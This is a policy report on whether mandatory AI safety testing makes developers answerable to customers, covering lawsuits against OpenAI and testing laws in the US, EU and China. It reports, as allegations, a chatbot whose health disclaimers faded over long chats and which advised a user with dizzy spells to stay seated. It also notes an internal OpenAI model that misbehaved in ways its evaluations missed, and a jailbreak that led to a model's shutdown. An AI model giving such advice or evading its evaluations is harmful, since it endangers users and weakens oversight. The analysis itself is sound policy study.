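# Does mandatory safety testing make AI developers accountable to their customers?

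## What does it mean for an AI developer to be accountable to its customers?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. People use them through chatbots like ChatGPT or through other companies' software. Developers usually test models for dangers before releasing them, and several governments now require such tests or are debating whether to. The rules mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable ones, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them. *Mandated testing* is a legal duty to assess a model's dangers before release, whether or not the developer must also publish the results or pass the tests.

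Mandatory safety testing makes a developer answerable at least to the government that enforces it. It is less obvious whether it also makes the developer answerable to its customers. *Customers* here means everyone who uses a model under its developer's terms, including consumers, businesses and government bodies, whether or not they pay.

Scott Winters was a customer in this sense. Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, began using ChatGPT in June 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model it then ran on. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from his lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleges that he first asked about geography, politics and Bible passages, and later about his health. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh kept going numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and reminded him to consult a healthcare provider. These reminders became rarer as the conversations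 grew longer. By the summer of 2025 he was asking about dizzy spells. ChatGPT told him he had had far fewer than would count as serious, and advised him to stay in his recliner. On July 13 he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility was a likely cause.

These are one side's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson responded in a statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care (MDLinx, *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*).

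OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024. Winters's lawyers allege that the company cut the testing short. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit over the same model, alleges more specifically that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a single week. But how would Winters have benefited if OpenAI had completed the testing?

Mandatory safety testing might have helped Winters a great deal. Testers might have noticed the disappearing disclaimers, OpenAI might have fixed the problem, and Winters might have gone to a doctor in June. But making him safer is different from making OpenAI accountable to him. A company can protect a customer without ever explaining anything to him, and one that fails to protect a customer can still answer to him at length in court.

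### Bovens's definition

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. People often use "accountable" as little more than a compliment, and Bovens complained in 2007 that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His definition is narrower, and an observer can check whether a relationship meets it.

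He broke the definition into seven conditions. The two sides must have (1) a relationship that puts the actor under (2) an obligation to (3) give reasons for (4) what it has done. The forum must be able to (5) question the actor and (6) judge its answers, and (7) the actor must risk consequences. The process has three stages. The actor informs the forum, the two debate whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and the forum reaches a verdict.

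Transparency falls short of accountability on Bovens's definition, because a company can publish a document without any particular forum scrutinising it. A *system card*, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, is therefore at most material for an account. Bovens also held that the actor must risk consequences, even if the forum never imposes them, whereas some scholars thought that reporting and debating were enough. He wrote "consequences" instead of "sanctions" to include rewards, bad publicity, vetoes, and bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but are good at getting people compensated. The forum can also rely on others to act, as an audit office may do when it exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

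The timing of pre-release testing is harder to reconcile with accountability. Bovens described accountability as retrospective, with actors accounting for what they have already done, but a pre-release test takes place before the model has had a chance to harm anyone. He also acknowledged that accountability serves prevention, and testing can fit his description fairly naturally. By the time anyone asks, the developer has already chosen its tests and decided to release the model, and it may or may not be able to explain those decisions.

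Bovens wrote about European officials and agencies, so applying his scheme to companies takes some care. An official's duty to explain comes with public office, while a company has such a duty only if a statute, contract or court imposes it or the company takes it on voluntarily. But customers can usually stop buying, an option citizens rarely have with a government agency.

### Four groups and their options

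Consumers like Winters mostly accept a developer's standard terms, and one cancelled subscription has no noticeable effect on the developer's revenue. A *deployer*, meaning a business that builds a developer's model into its own product or work, may be able to negotiate, and may have engineers who can run their own tests. Deployers are also accountable to the people affected by their use of the model, as developers point out. In comments in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, Salesforce argued that the deployer decides how to use a general tool and knows what the affected person has heard about it. Anthropic warned against holding developers solely responsible for all harms. Both companies had an obvious interest in how responsibility is divided.

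Governments that buy AI can write conditions into the purchase. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they use such conditions to demand outside audits, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. The same government may also regulate the developer, so people can easily mistake what it achieved as a regulator for what it achieved as a customer.

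*Third parties* are people harmed by an AI system who have no agreement with its developer. A customer and a third party can belong to the same family. Daily Journal (2026) described two lawsuits over the conversations between ChatGPT and Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One suit is over his suicide and the other is over the death of his mother, who was a third party because only he had used the product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) covered the case of a woman who alleged that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. She had no account to cancel, but she went to court, and a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for the time being.

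Dissatisfied customers have two options, according to the economist Albert Hirschman's classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can *exit*, by switching to a competitor or doing without, or use *voice*, by complaining to management or anyone else who will listen in the hope of getting the product changed. Exit takes little effort, but the firm sees only that revenue has dropped and must guess why. Voice supplies the reasons but takes more work, and managers tend to listen harder when they fear that the complainers will leave. Hirschman also worried that exit could weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality would leave first and take the best complaints with them. In his account, loyalty keeps some of them around long enough to object.

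In Bovens's terms, customers who leave (exit) impose a consequence on the developer without getting an explanation, while customers who complain (voice) ask for an explanation that the developer may be free to withhold. Both exit and voice serve mainly to improve the product's future quality, but someone already injured needs *redress*, which is compensation or correction obtained from the developer directly or through a court.

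Winters could have stopped using ChatGPT on any day before July 13. By his own account, he trusted its advice over relatives who urged him to see a doctor, so he had no reason to stop. The option to leave is a poor way to hold a developer accountable when customers cannot tell that the product is failing. Winters now wants damages and an order compelling OpenAI to adopt reasonable safeguards for other users. MobileSyrup's *Man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* noted that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so such an order would have to concern the company's later models.

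### What testers do before a release

Testers measure *dangerous capabilities* by giving the model tasks that could help someone cause harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or solving a step in producing a pathogen. They then compare the results with a threshold. Many developers publish their thresholds beforehand in a *safety framework*, which also states which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.

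In *red-teaming*, people, and increasingly other AI models, attack a model's safeguards by trying to obtain what it should refuse. They rephrase a forbidden request, present it as fiction or spread it over several messages, and record which attempts succeed. OpenAI (2025) listed among its safety measures a red-teaming network, a bounty programme for people who report flaws, and work with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

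Testers also check *ordinary behaviour*, the way a model responds to people who aren't trying to break it. They run sample conversations and count the acceptable replies. Any test that could have helped Winters would be of this kind; a score for cyberattack skill has no bearing on his case. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published tests of a feature that gives the model short summaries of earlier warning signs. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are relative gains, so users can't learn from them how often the model still goes wrong.

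Such results depend heavily on which conversations the testers try. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, made this part of their case against OpenAI. Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege* reports their claim that GPT-4o scored 100% in the category for self-harm instructions on a test that consisted of asking one harmful question and moving on. Their complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, contrasts these isolated prompts with the long exchanges for which they say OpenAI designed the model. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade in long ones. The company was discussing people in crisis rather than people with dizzy spells, but the pattern resembles the one Winters describes.

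Better tests would narrow this gap but not close it. In 2026 OpenAI gave its own staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and saw it misbehave in ways that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use. Products also change after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In the fourteen months between GPT-4o's release and Winters's embolism, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-4o's replies and gave ChatGPT a memory that drew on users' past chats. Tests from the spring of 2024 could not have covered those changes, though OpenAI may have run other checks later.

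### Four duties under one name

People use "mandated testing" to refer to quite different obligations, which probably explains much of their disagreement about whether it creates accountability.

If a law imposed only a duty to test, the developer would learn something about its model, but perhaps nobody else would. In Bovens's terms, there would be an actor with no forum. A duty to publish lets customers, journalists and rivals read the results, but gives none of them a right to a reply. Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely contain enough detail for readers to tell how the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. They think some of that detail should stay confidential, which limits how much publication can reveal.

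A duty *to admit an outside assessor*, a tester or auditor independent of the developer, allows an outsider to question the developer. How much this achieves depends on the terms and on who sees the results. At present, developers that admit assessors mostly do so under individual contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor takes less on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the upper two are not yet feasible. Under their proposal, the full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version.

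Under a duty *to pass before release*, somebody sets a standard and can keep a model that fails it off the market. This comes close to the veto that Bovens counted among possible consequences. The duty alone doesn't determine who holds the veto or whether customers learn why a model passed. Lawmakers can combine these duties in almost any way, so they could set a strict pass mark without requiring developers to publish anything.

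According to NTIA, information from tests and audits can also help injured people recognise that an AI system caused their harm and decide whether to seek a remedy. The agency added that such information does not replace liability rules, and cited a warning from The Future Society, a policy organisation, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape responsibility. A test might therefore help another body hold the developer accountable, much as an audit office's reports help a parliament, or it might help the developer avoid being held accountable.

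The table below applies Bovens's elements to mandated testing and three other mechanisms: customers' choice between products, the contract between developer and customer, and lawsuits.

| | Mandated test | Customer choice | Contract | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forum** | Does the developer answer to a regulator, an assessor or its customers? | Are there enough alert customers for the developer to notice them leaving? | Which customers can negotiate terms, and which must accept them? | Who may sue: users, deployers, third parties? |
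| **Information** | What must the developer disclose, and to whom? | Can customers see a danger before it harms them? | Must the developer share test results or announce changes to the model? | Can the injured person obtain the test records? |
| **Questioning** | Who can challenge the results or demand more tests? | Does anyone have to reply to a complaint? | Can the customer inspect or audit? | What must the developer's staff explain under oath? |
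| **Judgement** | Who decides what is safe enough? | Do customers choose on safety, or on price and quality? | What did the developer actually promise? | Does a passed test count in the developer's favour? |
| **Consequences** | Can anyone stop the release or impose a fine? | Does losing customers cost more than fixing the fault? | Can the customer get more than a refund? | Can the developer pay, and does the money reach the injured person? |

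## Which laws require safety testing before release, and whom do they empower?

As of early December 2026, no American law requires frontier models to pass a safety test before release. California requires large developers to publish what they test for and what they find, and New York will require much the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union requires tests and can fine developers that skip them, but developers don't need permission to release a model there, as they do in China. The US federal government has shown that it can take a model away from customers without a testing law.

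Officials hold nearly all the power to punish developers under these rules. Customers mostly get access to published information and, in Europe and China, a way to file complaints.

### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduce that risk, weigh test results before a release and use outside assessors. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outsiders took part. They can include these disclosures in a system card.

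The legislature prescribed no tests or pass mark. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and breaks the law if it doesn't keep to them. A company with a vague framework therefore faces less legal risk under this rule than one with a precise framework. Developers can change their thresholds if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

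*Catastrophic risk* here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Winters's case meets neither condition, because he was one person and bad advice about dizzy spells isn't on the list. The same advice given to a million people wouldn't qualify either.

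Under SB 53, customers, like anyone else, can read the documents a developer publishes, except for what it redacts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each release report must include a way for people to contact the developer, but the law doesn't require the developer to answer. Members of the public can also report a *critical safety incident*, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. California exempts developers' reports from public-records requests. The office must produce annual summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymous, so customers won't learn from them whose model was involved.

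Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. Safety staff have stronger rights than customers. If a developer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, they can sue, ask for an injunction and recover their legal fees. The legislature evidently could have given customers a right to sue too, but it did not. SB 53 therefore gives Winters no new claim, though it preserves everyone's rights under other laws.

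Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents the act as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability that can be "evaluated, monitored, and enforced". The public can do some of the evaluating and monitoring but none of the enforcing. Brookings also notes that much of the act codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The main change is that a large developer can now have to pay a penalty for breaking its own promise.

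New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025 than in its final version. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have set a legal standard for release rather than a duty to publish. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align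 More Closely with California* confirms that enforcement also begins in January.

Unlike California, New York has added an office in its Department of Financial Services that will administer the act and share enforcement with the attorney general. Because this is the office's only job, it could monitor developers all year, whereas the attorney general has many other laws to enforce. But customers have no more say than they do in California.

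The retreat in New York fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier safety bill that spring.

### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires more of developers and gives customers more that they can use. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document how it trained and tested the model. Developers have further duties if their model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and they must reduce the risks they find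 and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Bad medical advice to millions of people might qualify, although the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with the Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to send a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must always examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators. It has to publish only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic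 and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign have to find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer must report to the AI Office but doesn't need a licence to release a model, and the Commission may intervene afterwards.

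The Act entitles deployers, which it calls "downstream providers" when they build a model into their own AI systems, to documents that enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Under the Act's annexes, the file that the AI Office can request for a model with systemic risk must include evaluation results. The list for deployers covers matters such as intended tasks, usage policies, input formats and training data, but not evaluation results. A company building a health app could learn from the listed information how long a prompt the model accepts, but not how often the model gives dangerous advice. The company might argue that it needs the test results to understand the model's limitations, but the list doesn't make clear that it's entitled to them.

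Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that believes a developer has broken the rules can file a complaint with the AI Office, setting out the facts, the provisions concerned and its reasons. The Act doesn't require the Office to investigate, hold a hearing or even reply, so the deployer may prompt the Office to contact the developer but has no right to take part in their discussions. Consumers can't use this procedure, but they can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. That authority must take complaints into account but doesn't owe the complainant any particular result.

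Collective actions come closer to making developers accountable to their customers. Consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act under the EU's directive on representative actions, because the Act was added to the list of laws the directive covers. An approved organisation can ask a court to stop an infringement that harms consumers' collective interests, and can seek redress on their behalf. Unlike the AI Office, the court has to give the organisation an answer. But the directive doesn't create a new right to damages, so a claim for them has to rest on other EU or national law. For someone with Winters's injuries, that would most likely be product liability law.

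EU lawmakers have also postponed the part of the Act that would give deployers the most information about test results. Providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, will have to show that the systems meet set requirements before selling them, mostly through an internal check. They will also have to give deployers instructions that include the level of accuracy in testing. These rules were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Until the rules apply, a bank buying a credit-scoring system has to obtain the accuracy figures by contract.

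### China

China has the clearest working example of a requirement to test before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers general chatbots. The provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials then try out the model, and the national regulator adds successful services to a public list, which has hundreds of entries. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file.

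Unlike the American states, China has a numerical pass mark. In a 2024 technical document, its cybersecurity standards committee listed 31 risks and told providers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. Providers test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should. The 5% limit protects users from a chatbot that passes by refusing everything.

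The first group of risks on the list concerns political content, including incitement to subvert state power and harm to national unity. Brookings describes the Chinese approach as prescriptive and centralised, emphasising state control. But the list also includes discrimination, violations of privacy and damage to people's health. For higher-stakes services, including medical information and psychological counselling, it also covers inaccurate and unreliable answers. Testing for such answers is much closer to Winters's problem than anything in SB 53. However, his was a general chatbot that drifted into medicine, and separate test questions wouldn't reveal how its behaviour changed over months of conversation.

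China's pre-release test doesn't itself make developers answer to users. Users can check that a service is on the list, but they can't see its score, dispute the choice of questions or challenge an approval. If a service breaks the rules later, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend it. The Interim Measures also oblige providers to set up an accessible complaints channel, publish how long a response will take, deal with complaints promptly and report back. Users can also report violations to the authorities. On paper, a Chinese user has a firmer right to a reply than a Californian one. That right comes from the rules on running a service, so China could have granted it without requiring the pre-release test.

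The Chinese state meets nearly all of Bovens's conditions for a forum because it asks the questions, judges the answers and can keep the product off the market. It also decides what "safe" means, so a chatbot would fail for giving users honest answers about Chinese politics, even though those answers would serve them well.

### Voluntary tests and a sudden shutdown in the United States

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. CAISI evaluates models before release if their developers submit them, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements to do so in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, with a focus on cybersecurity, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Customers have no say in whether a developer takes part.

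Ten days later the government issued a binding export-control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Mike Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. According to Sexton, the directive didn't follow from a systematic evaluation or from a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why, or what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

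Sexton wants a mandatory testing law, and the episode suits his argument. He also suspects that politics played a part, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but met a very different response, and that Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. That is suggestive, but nobody had reported a comparable jailbreak of GPT-5.5 to the administration, so the two cases are not directly comparable.

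The motive hardly matters to customers. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a flaw it might never have encountered. It got no hearing and no explanation that would have helped it decide whether to rely on the model again. The government could impose a severe consequence on Anthropic, and customers bore part of it. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the shutdown may have protected many other people, including third parties. A government can't always consult customers in an emergency, but it can explain its decision to them afterward.

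### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23.

The bill's requirements depend on a frontier developer's size. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California. It would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had done so, and then publish the audit report with redactions.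 A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would have to retain an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor with a federal licence and access to unredacted records at any time.

These assessors would apply a standard that no American law now contains. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighting each possible benefit and catastrophe by its size and probability. This is hard to judge because nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe that has never happened, and developers will be optimistic about benefits. A very useful model could also pass with a higher risk than a less useful one, even if the people at risk didn't receive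 the benefits.

The bill also would not require a model to meet this standard before release. An assessor that found an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The secretary would have to give reasons and state what the developer must do to have the order lifted, and the developer could demand an expedited hearing and go to court. The Fable 5 directive lacked these safeguards. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through such orders, though an administration might still try to justify an export-control directive on other grounds.

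Customers would get the audit reports and, indirectly, the reasons for any order, if the government published them. Trahan's office lists no right for customers to take part in a hearing, even if they depend on the model. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order. However, only the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the reporting and assessment duties. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* (2026), a summary of the bill, adds that the assessors' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. It also describes broad immunity for the assessors, with a narrow right to sue over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

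The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute it targets. Generally applicable laws would remain in place. Customers would lose few enforceable rights, since the state laws gave them hardly any, but they could lose the chance to gain more from state legislatures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this pre-emption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

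The bill uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and lets officials raise it but not lower it. This smaller provision could matter more over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computing power. If a dangerous model one day needs only a tenth as much, the law won't cover it, and officials will have no power to change that. California at least requires a state department to review its definition every year and recommend changes.

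The terms may change anyway. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

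A July bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a plan to test frontier models before public release. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In ordinary negligence law, a company owes a duty of care to the people it might injure, and they can sue if it breaches that duty. In the version Reuters described, developers would give their proof to the commerce secretary, so customers would benefit directly only if the final bill also let them see the proof or rely on the duty in court.

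Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, and that government and private testers would then examine models continuously. This testing would cover changes that developers make after release. Independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to disclose risks and safeguards publicly. Cantwell left the penalties for later negotiation, so it isn't yet clear who could enforce the framework.

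Cantwell's ideas carry more weight since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, lists plans for independent testing, stronger consumer protection and clearer rules on when companies are responsible for harm. The plans are for January and have no bill numbers. They differ from the FRONTIER Act, which concentrates on testing and does little for consumers.

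### Should the United States have a gate?

Sexton objects that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft behind it requires anyone to decide before a release whether to withhold the model. He wants an independent evaluation before each frontier release, which either CAISI or licensed private assessors could run, and a ban on releasing models that fail. He compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison works for medicines and nuclear plants but is weaker for cars, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the government tests some cars and orders recalls afterwards.

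Sexton's better argument is that the government already has a veto. The Fable 5 directive showed that officials can halt a model when they choose, so Congress is deciding whether they must follow a procedure when they do. A statute could require them to base decisions on evidence, treat developers equally and give reasons. He thinks customers would benefit too, because clearance is useful to them only if it rests on evidence rather than on a developer's relationship with the White House.

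Sexton acknowledges that requiring approval before release could be slow. Developers release frontier models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. Delay also leaves customers without a better and possibly safer model. Sexton suggests that decisions should be temporary and reversible, and that defenders of critical infrastructure should get access first. Under the second proposal, officials would decide which customers can use a model first, and the others would want to know why they had to wait.

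Requiring government approval before release could also give politicians more power to punish companies they dislike. Sexton sees this as a drawback of giving the decision to the executive branch, and he acknowledges that using private assessors wouldn't remove it if the commerce secretary still made the final decision, as under the FRONTIER Act. Written reasons and quick access to a court would help, but a developer could still lose months of sales before winning its case.

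Mandatory testing also depends on the government's capacity to do it. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton calls for at least $100 million a year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

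Whether testing has a deadline determines who is harmed if the agency is weak. An overworked CAISI facing a deadline would let models through unexamined, and customers might be reassured simply because a federal test exists. If there were no deadline, models would wait in a queue. Congress could avoid much of this problem by funding enough testers, and $100 million a year is small compared with the $10 billion in AI spending that makes a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

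Sexton's gate is meant to stop models that could help someone build a bioweapon or carry out a major cyberattack, so it would do little for Winters even if it were fast, fair and well funded. Those dangers threaten customers along with everyone else and are a good reason to test. To catch bad medical advice as well, lawmakers would have to require developers to test for everyday harms, as China has partly done. To make developers answer for those harms, lawmakers would also have to give customers a way to see and contest the results.

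| | **Who tests** | **Standard** | **Who sees the results** | **Who can punish** | **What a customer can do** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Developer, with outside assessors as its framework provides | Developer's own framework, for catastrophic risks | Public, in summary and with redactions | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | Read the reports, contact the developer, report an incident; no right to sue under the act |
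| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 1, 2027) | Developer | Developer's own framework, for catastrophic risks | Public and state officials | Attorney general and a new state office: up to $1 million for a first violation | Read the published framework; no role in enforcement |
| **EU AI Act** | Developer, normally with outside evaluators under the code; Commission if it chooses | State-of-the-art evaluation of systemic risks | AI Office; public summaries in some cases | Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restriction or recall | Deployers get documents and can complain to the AI Office; consumer organisations can bring collective actions |
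| **China, Interim Measures** | Provider or its contractor, then officials | Fixed pass rates across 31 risks, including political content | Regulator; public sees only the list of approved services | Regulator: refusal to approve, correction orders, suspension | Complain to the provider, which must respond, or report it to the authorities |
| **US federal government, current practice** | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | No statutory standard | Government and developer; publication optional | No penalty for refusing a test; the government used export controls against Fable 5 | No formal role |
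| **FRONTIER Act, July bill** | Developer, annual auditor and, for the very largest, a licensed assessor | Compliance with its framework; for the very largest, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Public sees redacted audits; officials see more | Federal and opted-in state attorneys general; commerce secretary can suspend a model | Read the audits; existing rights under general laws remain |

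## What have the required tests told customers so far?

Most of these laws give customers little beyond published information, so their value to customers depends largely on what developers disclose. So far, developers have published a good deal about weapons and cyberattacks, but less that is useful about false answers and bad advice, which are what customers sue over. As of early December 2026, no American or European regulator appears to have penalised a developer under a testing law.

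### How firm are the published promises?

SB 53 is only as strict as the frameworks that developers write for themselves. Shortly before the law took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

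The marks look worse than they are. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Even a company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored only 54%. The marks are also based on what companies had written down, so a developer that works carefully but documents little would score badly.

The wording of the frameworks is harder to excuse. Most companies avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Some weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.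 An attorney general trying to prove a violation would have the same difficulty.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, covers more than safety. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The researchers had revised the questions and the list of companies, and those changes may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about how their models affect people after release, which is probably what a customer would most want to know.

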